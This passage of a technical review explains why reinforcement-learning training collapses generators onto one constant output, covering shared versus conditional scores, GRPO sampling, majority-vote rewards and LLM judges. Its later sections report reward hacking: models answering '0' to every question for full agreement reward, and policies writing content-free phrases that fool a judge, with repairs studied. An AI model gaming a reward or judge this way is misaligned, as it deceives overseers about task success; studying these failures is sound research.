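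The size of the fall depends on how the researcher shuffles the outputs. In the table, a shuffled output can be paired with its original condition by chance. If the researcher prevents this and the n conditions are equally common, the fall grows by a factor of n/(n − 1), so it doubles with two conditions.

Drug design provides a real table of outputs scored under each condition. A generator proposes molecules to fit a pocket on the surface of a protein, and a docking program estimates how well each molecule binds. *Delta Score* (2023) used the generator TargetDiff to produce 100 molecules for each of 20 pockets, kept the best-scoring molecule for each pocket, and docked those 20 molecules against every pocket in the test set. Only 2 of the 20 had their best score on their own pocket, and almost a quarter scored better on more than ten other pockets than on their own. *Rethinking Specificity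 in SBDD* (2024), which reports the same result, concludes that the molecules generally bind well to many pockets.

That is good evidence that the molecules were not specific, which matters because a drug that binds to unintended proteins can cause side effects. It is weaker evidence about the value of conditioning, because the experiment compared one molecule's scores across pockets, and some pockets may give nearly every molecule a high score. For example, if every output earned 1.5 more under condition 2, S1 would score higher under condition 2 (1.5) than under condition 1 (1), but it would still be the best output for condition 1. Adding the same amount to every output's reward under one condition raises V_one and V_cond equally, so the gap between them doesn't change. Measuring that gap requires comparing different molecules in the same pocket.

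**Testing the reward model.** When a learned model supplies the reward, a small fall after shuffling may mean that either the generator or the reward model is ignoring the condition. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) uses shuffling to test reward models, pairing solutions with the wrong mathematics questions to find out how much the scores depend on the question. To tell which model is responsible, a researcher can include a few outputs that are known to suit one condition and not another. If their scores also barely change, the reward model is ignoring the condition.

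The choice of substitute conditions matters too. *Poolwise* (2026), a method for evaluating reward models, rescores each response under four random prompts, the four most similar prompts, prompts of nearly the same length, and related prompts that ask for something else. It also uses rewordings of the original prompt, which should change the score little. For a robot designer, swapping a tunnel for a wall is an easy test, but swapping it for a slightly lower tunnel would show whether the generator has learned to distinguish one tunnel from another.

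Random noise in the scores inflates the estimated gap. V_cond takes a separate maximum for each condition, and each maximum tends to pick an output that scored high by chance. V_one takes one maximum over averages across all conditions, where the noise mostly cancels out. In Chen's example, ten models each have a 10% chance of answering a question correctly. If each tries once, independently, at least one succeeds 65% of the time, although no way of choosing a model in advance can do better than 10%. If the same were true of every question, the models would be interchangeable and conditioning would have no value, but the gap estimated from the recorded scores would be about 55 points.

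Fowler and colleagues found that this bias raised estimates of the best achievable accuracy by up to 8.7% when they ran each model ten times per question. Luck probably accounts for some of the 91.6% in the routing table. It probably also accounts for some of the gap on one collection of randomly generated satisfiability problems, where the virtual best solver appeared 12 times faster than the single best solver, but most competition entries could not beat the single best solver. Lindauer and colleagues note that most of the strongest solvers there were randomized and had run only once per instance. A simple remedy is to choose the best output for each condition using half of the runs and score it on the other half.

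### When one output is the right choice

If the gap is small, a constant output may be sensible. Fowler and colleagues estimated that choosing the best of 21 models for each question would raise accuracy on TruthfulQA only from 98.8% to 99.5%, but would raise it from 70.5% to 86.4% on MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculations. Trying to close a small gap can also make results worse. On the collection of machine-learning problems with an improvement factor of 1.02, six of eight competition entries did about as well as the single best method or worse.

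A generator may also have an unreliable view of the condition. Suppose it sees a description z that identifies the condition correctly with probability q, and the two conditions are equally common. Choosing the specialist that matches the description earns q on average, while G earns 0.7. If the description is right less than 70% of the time, the best policy is to give G whatever the description, even though the true value of conditioning is still 0.3. In general, the most that a generator can earn from a description z is

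E_z max_y E[r(x, y) | z],

which is never below V_one or above V_cond. A generator that always gives G may therefore be responding correctly to poor descriptions, and clearer descriptions would do more for it than a different training algorithm.

Routing among models can do worse than using the best single model when the router misreads the question. RouterDC, one of the routers that Li and colleagues tested on the small models, averaged 61.3%, nearly seven points below the best single model. *The Routing Plateau* (2026), a study of 21 routing methods, attributes the remaining gap largely to routers' difficulty in predicting which models will succeed on hard questions. The routers see only the question, and some difficulties may become apparent only when a model attempts an answer. Information about the condition can also take a long time to compute. Lindauer and colleagues report that on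 industrial satisfiability problems, computing some of the features that a selector uses can take more than half of the total time allowed.

Each additional design may cost money. A language model can write a second program for almost nothing, but a manufacturer has to test a second robot, make tools for it and stock its parts. If each design costs c, measured in units of average reward, two specialists are worth 1 − 2c and the generic robot is worth 0.7 − c, so the specialists are better only if c is less than 0.3. With many conditions, the best solution may be a few designs that each serve a group of conditions. Li and colleagues found that the largest gains came from expanding a very small pool of models to a moderate one, and that further models added little. Specialists can also be cheaper than the generic option. Lee's final assignment of models to task types and languages produced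 262 correct answers for $3.33 per run, compared with 245 for $7.69 with the best single model.

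## Why does training settle on one output when better ones exist?

In the payoff table of the previous section, the generic output G earns 0.7 under both conditions, while the specialists S1 and S2 each earn 1 under their own condition and 0 under the other. A generator that matches specialists to conditions earns 1 on average, so if training ends with G every time, the reward is not the cause. The most likely explanation is that a network can learn which output does best on average before it learns which output suits which condition. By the time it can tell the conditions apart, it has almost stopped producing the specialists. Because it learns only from outputs it produces, it then has little chance to learn when to use them.

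### A shared score and a conditional score

A network gives each possible output a score, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities: an output's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its score. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, split the score into two parts in a small model:

score(x, y) = b(y) + w(x, y).

The shared part, b(y), is the same under every condition, while the conditional part, w(x, y), can differ between them. In a language model, some parameter changes make an output more likely whatever the prompt, and others do so only for certain prompts, although the model doesn't store the two parts as separate lists of numbers.

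For a given condition, the average update changes an output's score in proportion to its probability times its advantage. The conditional part of the score, w(x, y), receives only the change from condition x, while the shared part, b(y), receives the average of the changes from all conditions.

Suppose G, S1 and S2 each start with a probability of one third. The average reward is then 0.57 under either condition, which gives these advantages:

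| Output | Advantage under condition 1 | Advantage under condition 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | +0.13 | +0.13 | +0.13 |
| S1 | +0.43 | −0.57 | −0.07 |
| S2 | −0.57 | +0.43 | −0.07 |

The last column determines how the shared part changes, so G's shared score rises and both specialists' shared scores fall. S1 has the largest advantage under condition 1, but only the conditional part can use it.

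The next stage depends on how fast the conditional part learns. If both parts have the same learning rate, exact average updates raise G's probability to about 40% before the specialists overtake it. If the conditional part learns at a tenth of the speed, G reaches about 94% before it starts to fall. At a hundredth of the speed, the specialists' probabilities would fall far below one in a billion before recovering, so in a real run they never recover.

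Training favors G until its reward is no longer above average. Under condition 1, S2 earns nothing and lowers the average, so G's advantage stays positive until S1 is more than 7/3 times as likely as S2. To move away from G, the network therefore has to learn to prefer S1 under condition 1 and S2 under condition 2. The shared part can't do this, because it raises or lowers an output under both conditions at once.

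An untrained condition encoder slows down learning to distinguish conditions. Suppose the encoder represents condition 1 as +a and condition 2 as −a. The weights that read this number receive a gradient proportional to a, and their effect on the scores is also proportional to a, so the conditional part learns at a speed proportional to a². If a is one-tenth as large, the network learns to distinguish the conditions a hundred times more slowly. Training can improve the encoder, but the encoder's gradient passes through the same weights, so it is weak while those weights are small. This account fits the collapse in *Evolution through Large Models*, where the terrain networks learned from the reward alone, but the team did not measure how quickly the conditional and unconditional parts learned.

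Supervised learning shows a similar order of events. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) proved that, under symmetry assumptions about the data, deep linear networks with bias terms first learn the best answer that ignores the input. A bias term is a parameter that affects the output whatever the input is, much like b(y). Image-recognition networks went through the same early phase, as did networks without bias terms when the inputs resembled one another. All of these networks later learned to distinguish their inputs, so this early phase alone doesn't explain why reinforcement learning can stay at a constant answer.

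### Why the specialists stay rare

Once G has nearly all the probability, the average reward is about 0.7 under each condition. S1 then has an advantage of +0.3 under condition 1 and −0.7 under condition 2, an average of −0.2. When S1 appears, the updates raise its conditional score for condition 1 but lower its shared score. S1's reward is 1 under condition 1, so it would need a reward above 0.4 under condition 2 for the updates to the shared score to favor it over G.

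GRPO changes these numbers because it divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. If a group of eight contains seven copies of G and one S1, the normalized advantage of S1 is +2.65 under condition 1 and −2.65 under condition 2. The magnitude is √7 for any single odd output in a group of eight, regardless of the size of the reward difference. The two advantages cancel, so the shared part gets no net push toward or away from S1.

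Most groups contain no specialist at all. If S1 has a probability of 0.001, the chance that it appears in a group of eight is

1 − 0.999⁸ ≈ 0.8%.

That is about one group in 125, and half of those groups come from condition 2, where S1 earns nothing. If S2 is equally rare, 98.4% of groups consist entirely of G and contribute nothing to the reward part of the update. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) gives a more general formula, 1 − (1 − qμ)ⁿ, for the chance that a group of n outputs contains a success of a particular kind. Here q is the probability that the model starts that kind of solution, and μ is the probability that it then succeeds.

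Larger groups raise the chance of seeing S1 only slowly, to 3% with 32 outputs and 23% with 256. An even chance takes 693 outputs. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out that no group size produces a signal on a question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups with identical rewards and samples replacements. In the example, this would fill each batch with the few groups that contain a specialist, so training would waste fewer updates. It would not change the balance between groups in which S1 wins and groups in which it loses.

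A group can also contain useful differences and still miss the rare output. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculated how often this happens when rewards are either right or wrong. Let μ be the probability of a correct output and τ the probability of a rare subset of the correct outputs. The chance that a group of n has mixed rewards but no output from the rare subset is

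(1 − τ)ⁿ − (μ − τ)ⁿ − (1 − μ)ⁿ.

If each sample has a 50% chance of being correct (μ = 0.5) and a 1% chance of being one of the rare correct outputs (τ = 0.01), the chance that a group updates the model without including any of those rare outputs is 49% for groups of 2, 92% for groups of 8, 72% for groups of 32 and 8% for groups of 256. Very small groups often produce no update, and very large ones usually include the rare outputs, so the risk is highest at intermediate sizes, which are common in practice. These updates tend to move probability toward the correct outputs that were sampled. Because probabilities sum to one, the missing outputs can become less likely even though they were never scored. In a simulation with 128,000 possible outputs, 10,000 of them correct, Plyusov and colleagues found that the total probability of correct outputs rose at every group size, but at intermediate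 sizes most of the initially correct outputs became less likely.

Training on real questions also produces more and more groups of answers with little left to compare. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 20 epochs, or passes through the training questions, drawing eight answers per question. The share of questions with at least seven correct answers rose from 16% to 64%. Between epochs 5 and 20, training kept removing rare solutions but barely improved the typical answer. On two difficult test sets, average accuracy rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of questions that the model could solve at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

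### One baseline for all conditions, or one for each

Using a single baseline for all conditions adds another source of error when some conditions are easier than others. Suppose the reward for every output is 2 higher under condition 1, perhaps because that condition is flat ground. The value of conditioning stays the same, but when G is dominant, the average reward is now 2.7 under condition 1, 0.7 under condition 2, and 1.7 overall. The table shows the advantages with a single baseline of 1.7 and with a separate baseline for each condition.

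| Output | One baseline, condition 1 | One baseline, condition 2 | Own baseline, condition 1 | Own baseline, condition 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | +1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| S1 | +1.3 | −1.7 | +0.3 | −0.7 |
| S2 | +0.3 | −0.7 | −0.7 | +0.3 |

With the single baseline, every output has a positive advantage under the easy condition (condition 1) and a negative one under the hard condition (condition 2). Training therefore makes S2 more likely when it is sampled under condition 1, where it is the worst choice, and less likely when it is sampled under condition 2, where it is the best.

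Over unlimited samples these errors cancel. Under condition 2, G's advantage is also negative, and more negative than S2's, so the average update still favors S2. But the errors cancel only if S2 appears at its expected rate, and a specialist with a probability of 0.001 may not appear for hundreds of samples. Meanwhile, each batch of G from the easy condition makes G more likely there, even though the batch contains no evidence that G is better than any other output. A single baseline in effect adds a constant to every reward under a condition, and Huang and colleagues' analysis, described earlier, shows that constant rewards narrow the policy through sampling noise.

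Using a separate baseline for each condition removes the constant. An output then has a positive advantage only if its reward exceeds the policy's average reward under that condition. GRPO's group average is such a baseline, but PPO's value function can provide one only after it learns to distinguish the conditions. In the Sodarace runs, the value function's terrain network also had to learn from scratch, so its early predictions may have been close to a single baseline for all terrains.

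Even a perfect baseline does not fix the other problems. The right half of the table still averages −0.2 for each specialist, so the shared part still works against them, and the network still learns nothing from a group with no specialists.

### Plateaus in small models

Schaul and colleagues worked out the complete training dynamics for a task like the one in the payoff table, but without G. The task has two conditions and two outputs, and each output earns a reward of 1 only under its own condition. J₁ and J₂ are the probabilities that the policy gives the right output under conditions 1 and 2.

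The two conditions pull the shared part in opposite directions. The researchers measured the conflict by the cosine between the two conditions' gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed. In this task it is always −0.5. Writing u for J(1 − J), the rates of change are

dJ₁/dt = 2u₁² − u₁u₂ and dJ₂/dt = 2u₂² − u₁u₂.

The first term in each equation is what a condition gains from its own reward, and the second is what it loses to the other condition. If J₁ is 0.3 and J₂ is 0.1, J₁ rises at a rate of 0.069 and J₂ falls at 0.003. The generator gets worse at condition 2, even though it was right on that condition only one time in ten and the reward for it hasn't changed.

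If the first condition keeps improving at the second's expense, the policy approaches the point where J₁ is 1 and J₂ is 0. There it has collapsed to a constant output, giving S1 under both conditions. The average update is zero at that point and very small near it, which produces a long plateau in the reward curve. Schaul and colleagues call this combination of conflict and slow recovery ray interference. They calculated that, under one natural way of choosing starting policies with low rewards, more than half lie in a region where one condition improves at the other's expense. The plateau eventually ends, since the only stable solution has the right output under both conditions. But with eight conditions the policy went through several plateaus, each taking exponentially longer to leave than the one before.

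The researchers then removed one factor at a time. The problem largely disappeared when they replaced the shared parameters with separate ones for each condition. It also disappeared when they kept the shared parameters but used supervised learning, showing the network the right output for each condition. The gradients conflicted just as much, but the size of the update no longer depended on how often the policy produced the right output by itself. This may explain why Rubruck and colleagues' supervised networks stopped giving the constant answer.

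Because the policy learns from its own samples, training can be delayed for a long time even with a single condition. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) considers three options with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and a policy that starts with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. Ordinary policy-gradient training moved toward the second-best option and needed more than 7,000 updates to leave it. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), a worse starting point kept a policy near an inferior option for about 8 million updates. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) proves that in some tasks with long sequences of decisions, the delay can grow exponentially even if the policy starts uniform and every update is exact.

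Mei and Osband trace the delay to the options that are worse than the current favorite. These lower the average reward, so the favorite stays above average and keeps gaining probability. Under condition 1 of the payoff table, S2 lowers the average in this way, which helps G. If condition 1 were the only one, S2 would soon become rare and G would lose its advantage. With a shared score, S2's success under condition 2 helps keep it from becoming rare under condition 1, so it continues to help G there.

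Their remedy gives less weight to updates from rare outputs with below-average rewards. They proved that this leads to the best policy when each condition has its own parameters, but they also gave an example in which conflicting conditions share parameters and the method settles on an inferior mixture. In a test on images of handwritten digits, using a network with shared parameters, the method still recovered from bad starts faster than ordinary training.

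### What researchers have measured in language models

The calculations above involve only a few outputs. Experiments on language models have confirmed some of the steps, including that training on one question changes the outputs for others. None of the experiments below separates the shared part of the gradient from the conditional part, so the claim that the shared part gets ahead first rests on toy models and results from supervised learning.

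**Effects on other questions.** Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, used GRPO to train two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics questions. They counted the different answers each model gave to each question during training, and compared this with the count in the same number of samples from the starting model. When a model had not yet solved a question, all its answers to that question had earned zero, so they had contributed nothing to the reward part of the update. If each question had its own parameters, the model should have kept answering these unsolved questions as the starting model did.

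The trained models gave fewer different answers to unsolved questions than the starting models did. They also solved fewer training questions in total than the starting models did with the same number of attempts. Song and colleagues conclude that the narrowing of answers on solved questions had spread to unsolved ones. The KL penalty in their training is an unlikely cause, because it pulled the model back toward its starting behavior. However, the trained and starting models may have left somewhat different questions unsolved, so the two averages may not cover the same set. The experiment also measured variety within each question, so it does not show that the model gave the same answer to different questions.

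Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, measured the spread more directly. For a small update on output y to question x, the change in the log-probability of output y′ to question x′ is approximately

η · A(x, y) · K,

where η is the learning rate, A is the advantage, and K is the inner product of the gradients of the two log-probabilities. K is zero if the two outputs depend on entirely separate parameters. In the small model above, the shared score b(y) is what makes it nonzero between conditions.

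Computing K for a whole language model takes too much computation, so the researchers tracked its effects. They recorded how each update changed the probabilities of solutions that the starting model had written for other questions. These side effects grew during training, and correct solutions to other questions became less likely. Checkpoints with more of this interference tended to have a larger drop in the share of problems they could solve within 128 attempts.

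The same study contains what may be the closest natural parallel to G. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math, a family of mathematics models, solves problems either by writing code or by reasoning in ordinary language. Ordinary language was more accurate on the training questions, but code was more accurate on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems used only for testing. During training the model gradually switched to ordinary language on Minerva too. Since Minerva was not part of training, the reward did nothing to preserve the use of code there. For the model with 1.5 billion parameters, average accuracy on Minerva still rose from 16.8% to 24.0%, but the share of problems it could solve within 256 attempts fell from 70.7% to 65.1%.

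*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which it is easy to see one choice spread to every prompt. The researchers took multiple-choice questions, labeled each copy A or B, and fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters to answer in one of two roles. As "Alice" it answered correctly on A and refused on B, and as "Bob" it did the reverse. After this stage, the model chose each name about half the time, whatever the label.

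The researchers then applied reinforcement learning using only questions labeled A, rewarding correct answers. The probability of answering as Alice rose to nearly 1 on both labels. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to zero on B, even though the questions were identical. The model could have kept its accuracy on B by continuing to answer some of those questions as Bob. Training on B alone instead selected Bob and caused refusals on A.

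Barzdukas and colleagues explain the result with a model in which the generator is a weighted mixture of fixed policies, and the weights do not depend on the prompt. In the terms used above, the choice of role has a shared part but no conditional part. They proved that training drives a policy's weight to zero unless its average reward is the highest. If several policies tie for the highest, any initial lead in weight among them grows. When the fixed policies are G, S1 and S2, G takes all the weight because its average reward is 0.7, compared with 0.5 for S1 and S2.

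A larger version had six labels and twenty roles. Each role answered on three labels and refused on the other three. When the researchers trained on labels A, D and F, the model settled on the one role that answered on all three, and its accuracy on the other labels fell to zero. This is closer to the selection of G, because several conditions together favored one policy that worked on all of them.

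The researchers describe the setup as artificial. They taught the model its roles in advance and started it with a choice of name that ignored the label. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a model's choice doesn't depend on the label at the start, but not how often ordinary models begin that way. A variant suggests the separation is not always so complete. When one role reasoned in English and the other in Chinese, training on B made the model always reason in Chinese on B, but it sometimes returned to English on A.

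**Abilities that survive without being used.** Zhou and Li tested whether a model forgets how to produce rare solutions or still can but no longer starts them. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target, because a computer can list every valid solution. They grouped the solutions by opening, meaning the first number and operation, such as "4 ×" for the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24.

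In one experiment, a model with 3 billion parameters was trained with PPO. Between steps 50 and 275, its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 5% to 29%, while the share of all valid solutions that it found in 320 attempts per puzzle fell from 34% to 11%. The drop was concentrated at the start of the solution. Between an early and a late version of the model, the average log-probability per token of valid solutions fell 16 times as much before the first operation as after it.

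They then supplied the opening (the first number and operation) and let the model continue. This raised the late model's rate of valid solutions with a given opening from 1.8% to 21.2%. The early model reached only 11.3% with the same help, so the model had become better at completing these solutions but less likely to start them. The researchers also found 28 openings that the early model had used but the late model never used successfully in 320 attempts. When given these openings, the late model completed 53% of its attempts.

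All valid Countdown solutions earn the same reward, so dropping some of them did not lower the model's expected reward. The experiment also concerns variety within a puzzle, not the use of one output for every puzzle. It still supports the step in the argument where G displaces the specialists but the model can still produce them. If a robot generator collapses in the same way, it may still be able to write a good tunnel walker if given the first few lines of the program.

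That may be less true of long outputs. A Countdown opening leaves only six to ten tokens to write, whereas the opening of a school mathematics solution can leave hundreds. Zhou and Li found that when models were given a first calculation they no longer chose themselves, they still completed the solution successfully 85% of the time on GSM8K and 71% of the time on a harder set of problems. But on these longer tasks, mistakes after the opening became a second source of failure.

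## Can a reward make the same output right for every input?

In the previous section, the reward favored specialists, but training failed to reach them. Other rewards give the maximum score to the same output under every condition. Conditioning then cannot increase the reward, and maximizing the reward more effectively can worsen the collapse. Researchers have seen this problem when the reward is agreement among a model's own answers or the verdict of a second language model acting as a judge.

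### Why a fixed answer earns full marks for agreement

Majority-vote training uses the model's most common answer as the label and gives a reward of 1 to each sample that matches it. The method relies on the fact that a model's most common answer is right more often than a single sample.

The reward itself measures only agreement. The table compares it with accuracy for four imaginary models.

| Model | Majority-vote reward | Accuracy |
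|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 | 100% |
| Right in 60% of samples, with scattered errors | About 0.6 | 60% |
| Gives each question its own fixed wrong answer | 1 | 0% |
| Answers "0" to every question | 1 | The share of questions whose answer is 0 |

A model in training usually resembles the second row. It can raise its reward either by becoming more reliable or by settling on any single answer.

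Once all the samples for a question agree, the reward no longer changes the policy. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that a policy with one answer for every question is also stable against small departures. If a sample gives a different answer, it loses the vote and gets no reward, so the next update makes that answer less likely.

A policy that gives every question its own correct answer is stable for the same reason. The reward therefore explains why a model would stay at a constant answer, but not why it would get there. Ye and colleagues attribute the move to a constant answer to shared parameters. In their simplified model, each answer has a bias term that is the same for every question, like the shared score b(y) in the previous section. If "0" wins the vote on more questions in a batch than any other answer, its bias rises. This makes "0" more likely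 on every question, so it wins the vote on more of them. The proof holds the other parameters fixed, so it shows a tendency but not that every run must end this way.

### Training runs that ended in one answer

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used majority voting to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, drawing 32 answers per question. They tested the trained model on three held-out sets of competition problems. With two of the three training sets, its best accuracy was about double the starting model's and matched that of a model trained with real answers.

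The third training set, DAPO, contains about 17,000 harder problems. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the level that training with real answers eventually reached, and then fell sharply. At the same point, the majority-vote reward jumped and the model moved abruptly away from its starting distribution. Its outputs became essentially random tokens followed by a final answer that was nearly independent of the question. Training on the easier MATH set led to a similar collapse after more than two passes through the data.

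Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving the same response to every input is an optimal policy under this reward. They expect training to find this policy when doing so is easier than learning to solve the problems.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the model could still solve the problems. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a general-purpose model with 3 billion parameters, on science questions. With majority voting, performance improved at first but collapsed after 500 steps. At step 846, the model's working reached the correct mass, 68.4 grams, for a question about preparing a sucrose solution, and the correct expression for a question about the maximum speed of a wheel. The model gave 0 as its final answer to both and received the full reward.

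Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, found the same pattern in a mathematics model. It correctly added 109 and 33 to get 142, but then gave 0 as its answer.

The KL penalty may explain why the working survived in these examples. The penalty adds up over tokens, so changing a short final answer adds much less to it than changing a long solution. Ye and colleagues measured the two parts separately during majority-vote training and found that divergence from the starting model rose sharply on answer tokens but much more slowly on the working. The working did not survive in the DAPO run, where the penalty's weight was 0.001 rather than the 0.005 Ye and colleagues used. The runs also differed in model, data and algorithm, so the weaker penalty may not be the reason.

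A model can collapse onto one answer per question without collapsing onto one answer for all questions. Shafayat and colleagues also trained a model on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, AIME, without their answers. For almost every problem, the model ended up giving the same answer each time it was sampled, but the answers still differed between problems and accuracy stayed high. The researchers conjecture that with only 30 problems, the model soon reached agreement on each one and the updates stopped. A large training set keeps supplying new questions on which the samples disagree, and giving one answer to every question makes the samples agree on all of them.

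The starting model also matters. Rahman and colleagues found that only models with extra mathematical pretraining improved under majority voting. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, made no progress on mathematics, but a version of the same base model did improve after the researchers had first trained it on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked solutions. But a stronger starting model may only delay the problem. Ye and colleagues found that a 14-billion-parameter model avoided immediate collapse under majority voting but still declined late in training.

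Some researchers reward confidence instead of agreement. One such reward, self-certainty, measures how far the model's next-token predictions are from giving every token equal probability. It doesn't depend on whether the output answers the question, so a fixed text that the model writes with great confidence scores well for every input. Rahman and colleagues saw performance collapse under this reward in every setting they tested. A related reward for low entropy led one of Zhang and colleagues' models to repeat itself until it reached the length limit.

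### Judges that accept answers with no content

A judge that sees the correct answer can also reward a constant output. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to supply the reward. The judge saw the question and a reference answer, and decided whether the response matched the reference.

In one training run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had stopped solving problems and wrote only phrases that introduce a solution, which the judge consistently accepted.

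The researchers then gave several judges ten responses with no content, on five sets of questions. The judge from the collapsed run accepted them 66.8% of the time on average. GPT-4o accepted 14.6%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), a constant response also reached an 86.5% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a published benchmark that uses a language model as its judge.

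These acceptance rates limit the value of conditioning. On a collection of AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, the 72-billion-parameter judge accepted the most successful phrase for 90.9% of the questions, so a policy that always wrote this phrase would earn an average reward of 0.909. A policy that solved every problem could earn at most 1, so the value of conditioning is at most 0.091.

The practical incentive is stronger than that limit implies, because no small model solves every problem. If the judge rejected all wrong solutions, a model that wrote full solutions would have to be right about nine times in ten to earn as much reward as the constant phrase. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 18% of the 2024 AIME problems after training with real answers. The constant phrase is not strictly optimal under this judge, but it earns far more than such a model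 can by solving the problems.

To repair the judge, Zhao and colleagues trained it on truncated answers. They took 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 judging examples, had another model write new solutions, and kept only the first sentence of each. They labeled these sentences as incorrect and added them to the original examples. The table shows how often three judges with 7 billion parameters accepted the ten empty responses.

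| Judge | Average acceptance | Highest for any response and question set |
|---|---|---|
| No judge training | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Trained on the 160,000 examples | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Trained with the 20,000 truncated answers added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Ordinary judge training accounts for most of the fall in the average. The truncated answers matter more for the worst case, which is important because one working phrase is enough for a policy in training to exploit. The repaired judge was about as good at ordinary judging. Its agreement with human graders was 0.90, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.91 without the truncated answers.

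These rates cover ten responses chosen in advance. The researchers kept them out of the training data, so the result shows that the repair generalizes to some new phrases, but a policy under optimization can produce many others.

Simpler changes to the judge had mixed results. Leaving the question out of the 72-billion-parameter judge's prompt, so that it compared the response only with the reference answer, cut average acceptance on GSM8K from 87.6% to zero. On a set of open-ended reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Step-by-step reasoning with a vote over five verdicts lowered the large judge's overall acceptance rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the untrained 7-billion-parameter judge's rate from 12.6% to 40.4%.

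### Repairs for agreement rewards

The most direct fix is to set the labels before training, so the policy can't change them. Shafayat and colleagues had the starting model vote once on every question, stored the results, and used them as the training labels. A model that always answers "0" is then rewarded only on questions whose stored label is 0, so the constant answer is no longer optimal. Training became much more stable, and accuracy was comparable to that of ordinary majority voting.

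Fixed labels preserve the starting model's mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues tested a teacher that changes slowly. The teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's, and at each step the old average keeps between 99% and 99.99% of the weight. The teacher's majority answer is the student's label. After training on about 14,000 DAPO questions, Qwen3-8B scored 94.0% on GSM8K with the slow teacher and 88.4% with a frozen one.

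With a slow teacher, a constant answer is still optimal, because the student would earn the full reward if it and the teacher both answered "0" to everything. But the student cannot quickly shift the teacher's labels to "0", since each step changes the teacher very little. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, training with this teacher stayed stable on both MATH and DAPO, while ordinary majority voting collapsed on both.

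In another version of their method, Zhang and colleagues used a larger model to rephrase each question. The majority answer to the original question became the label for the rephrased one, and the majority answer to the rephrased question became the label for the original. This makes it harder to earn a reward with an answer that depends on one wording.

A model that answers "0" to both wordings still earns full marks. Training with rephrased questions stayed stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the MATH questions may allow more varied rewording. When Ye and colleagues later ran this method for ten passes through the data, it drifted toward high-entropy outputs. A reward would have to compare unrelated questions to rule out a constant answer, which a later section covers.

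**Masking the answer.** Ye and colleagues still reward agreement, but they exclude the final answer's tokens from the update. When a sampled solution wins the vote, the update makes its working more likely but does not directly make its answer more likely. Their full method also gives partial credit based on how common each answer is, and adds short answers that the model gives after comparing pairs of its own solutions.

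The next table shows average scores over nine tests for Qwen2.5-7B. For majority voting, the researchers used the best checkpoint, from before the collapse.

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Majority voting | 41.4 |
| Full method without the mask | 42.2 |
| Full method | 43.3 |
| Real answers | 43.9 |

The differences in score were modest, but the mask had a large effect on stability. The full method remained stable through ten passes over the training questions, and removing the mask brought the collapse back. When the answer tokens kept 25% of their normal weight in the update instead of none, training remained stable. At 50% it gradually deteriorated, and at 75% it collapsed quickly.

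Masking blocks an easy route to the constant answer but does not lower the reward for it, so a model whose working led to 0 on every question would still receive the full reward. Ye and colleagues checked whether the working was becoming uniform within each group of samples and found no sign of it. They tested the mask on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

**Stopping early and choosing easier questions.** Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all their test sets, so a small set of questions with known answers can be used to decide when to stop. Holding out 1% of DAPO was enough to stop close to the peak. Training on only the easiest third of DAPO also considerably delayed the collapse, and accuracy reached a level comparable to training on the whole set with real answers. They could select the easy questions without an answer key by choosing those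 on which the starting model's answers agreed with each other most often.

### When wrong votes cancel out

The early gains from majority voting are surprisingly large for a reward that often reinforces wrong answers. In October 2026, Wilson, Huang and Huang argued in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that most of these errors cancel. Each training step sums the updates from many questions. A question's majority-vote update differs from the update a verified answer would give only when the majority answer is wrong. The effect of these differences depends on whether they point the same way across questions.

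The sum of 100 errors of equal size is about 10 times as large as one error if they point in unrelated directions, and 100 times as large if they all point the same way. The correct part of the update shares a direction across questions, so in a large batch it outgrows unrelated errors, however many labels are wrong, but it can't outgrow errors that also share a direction.

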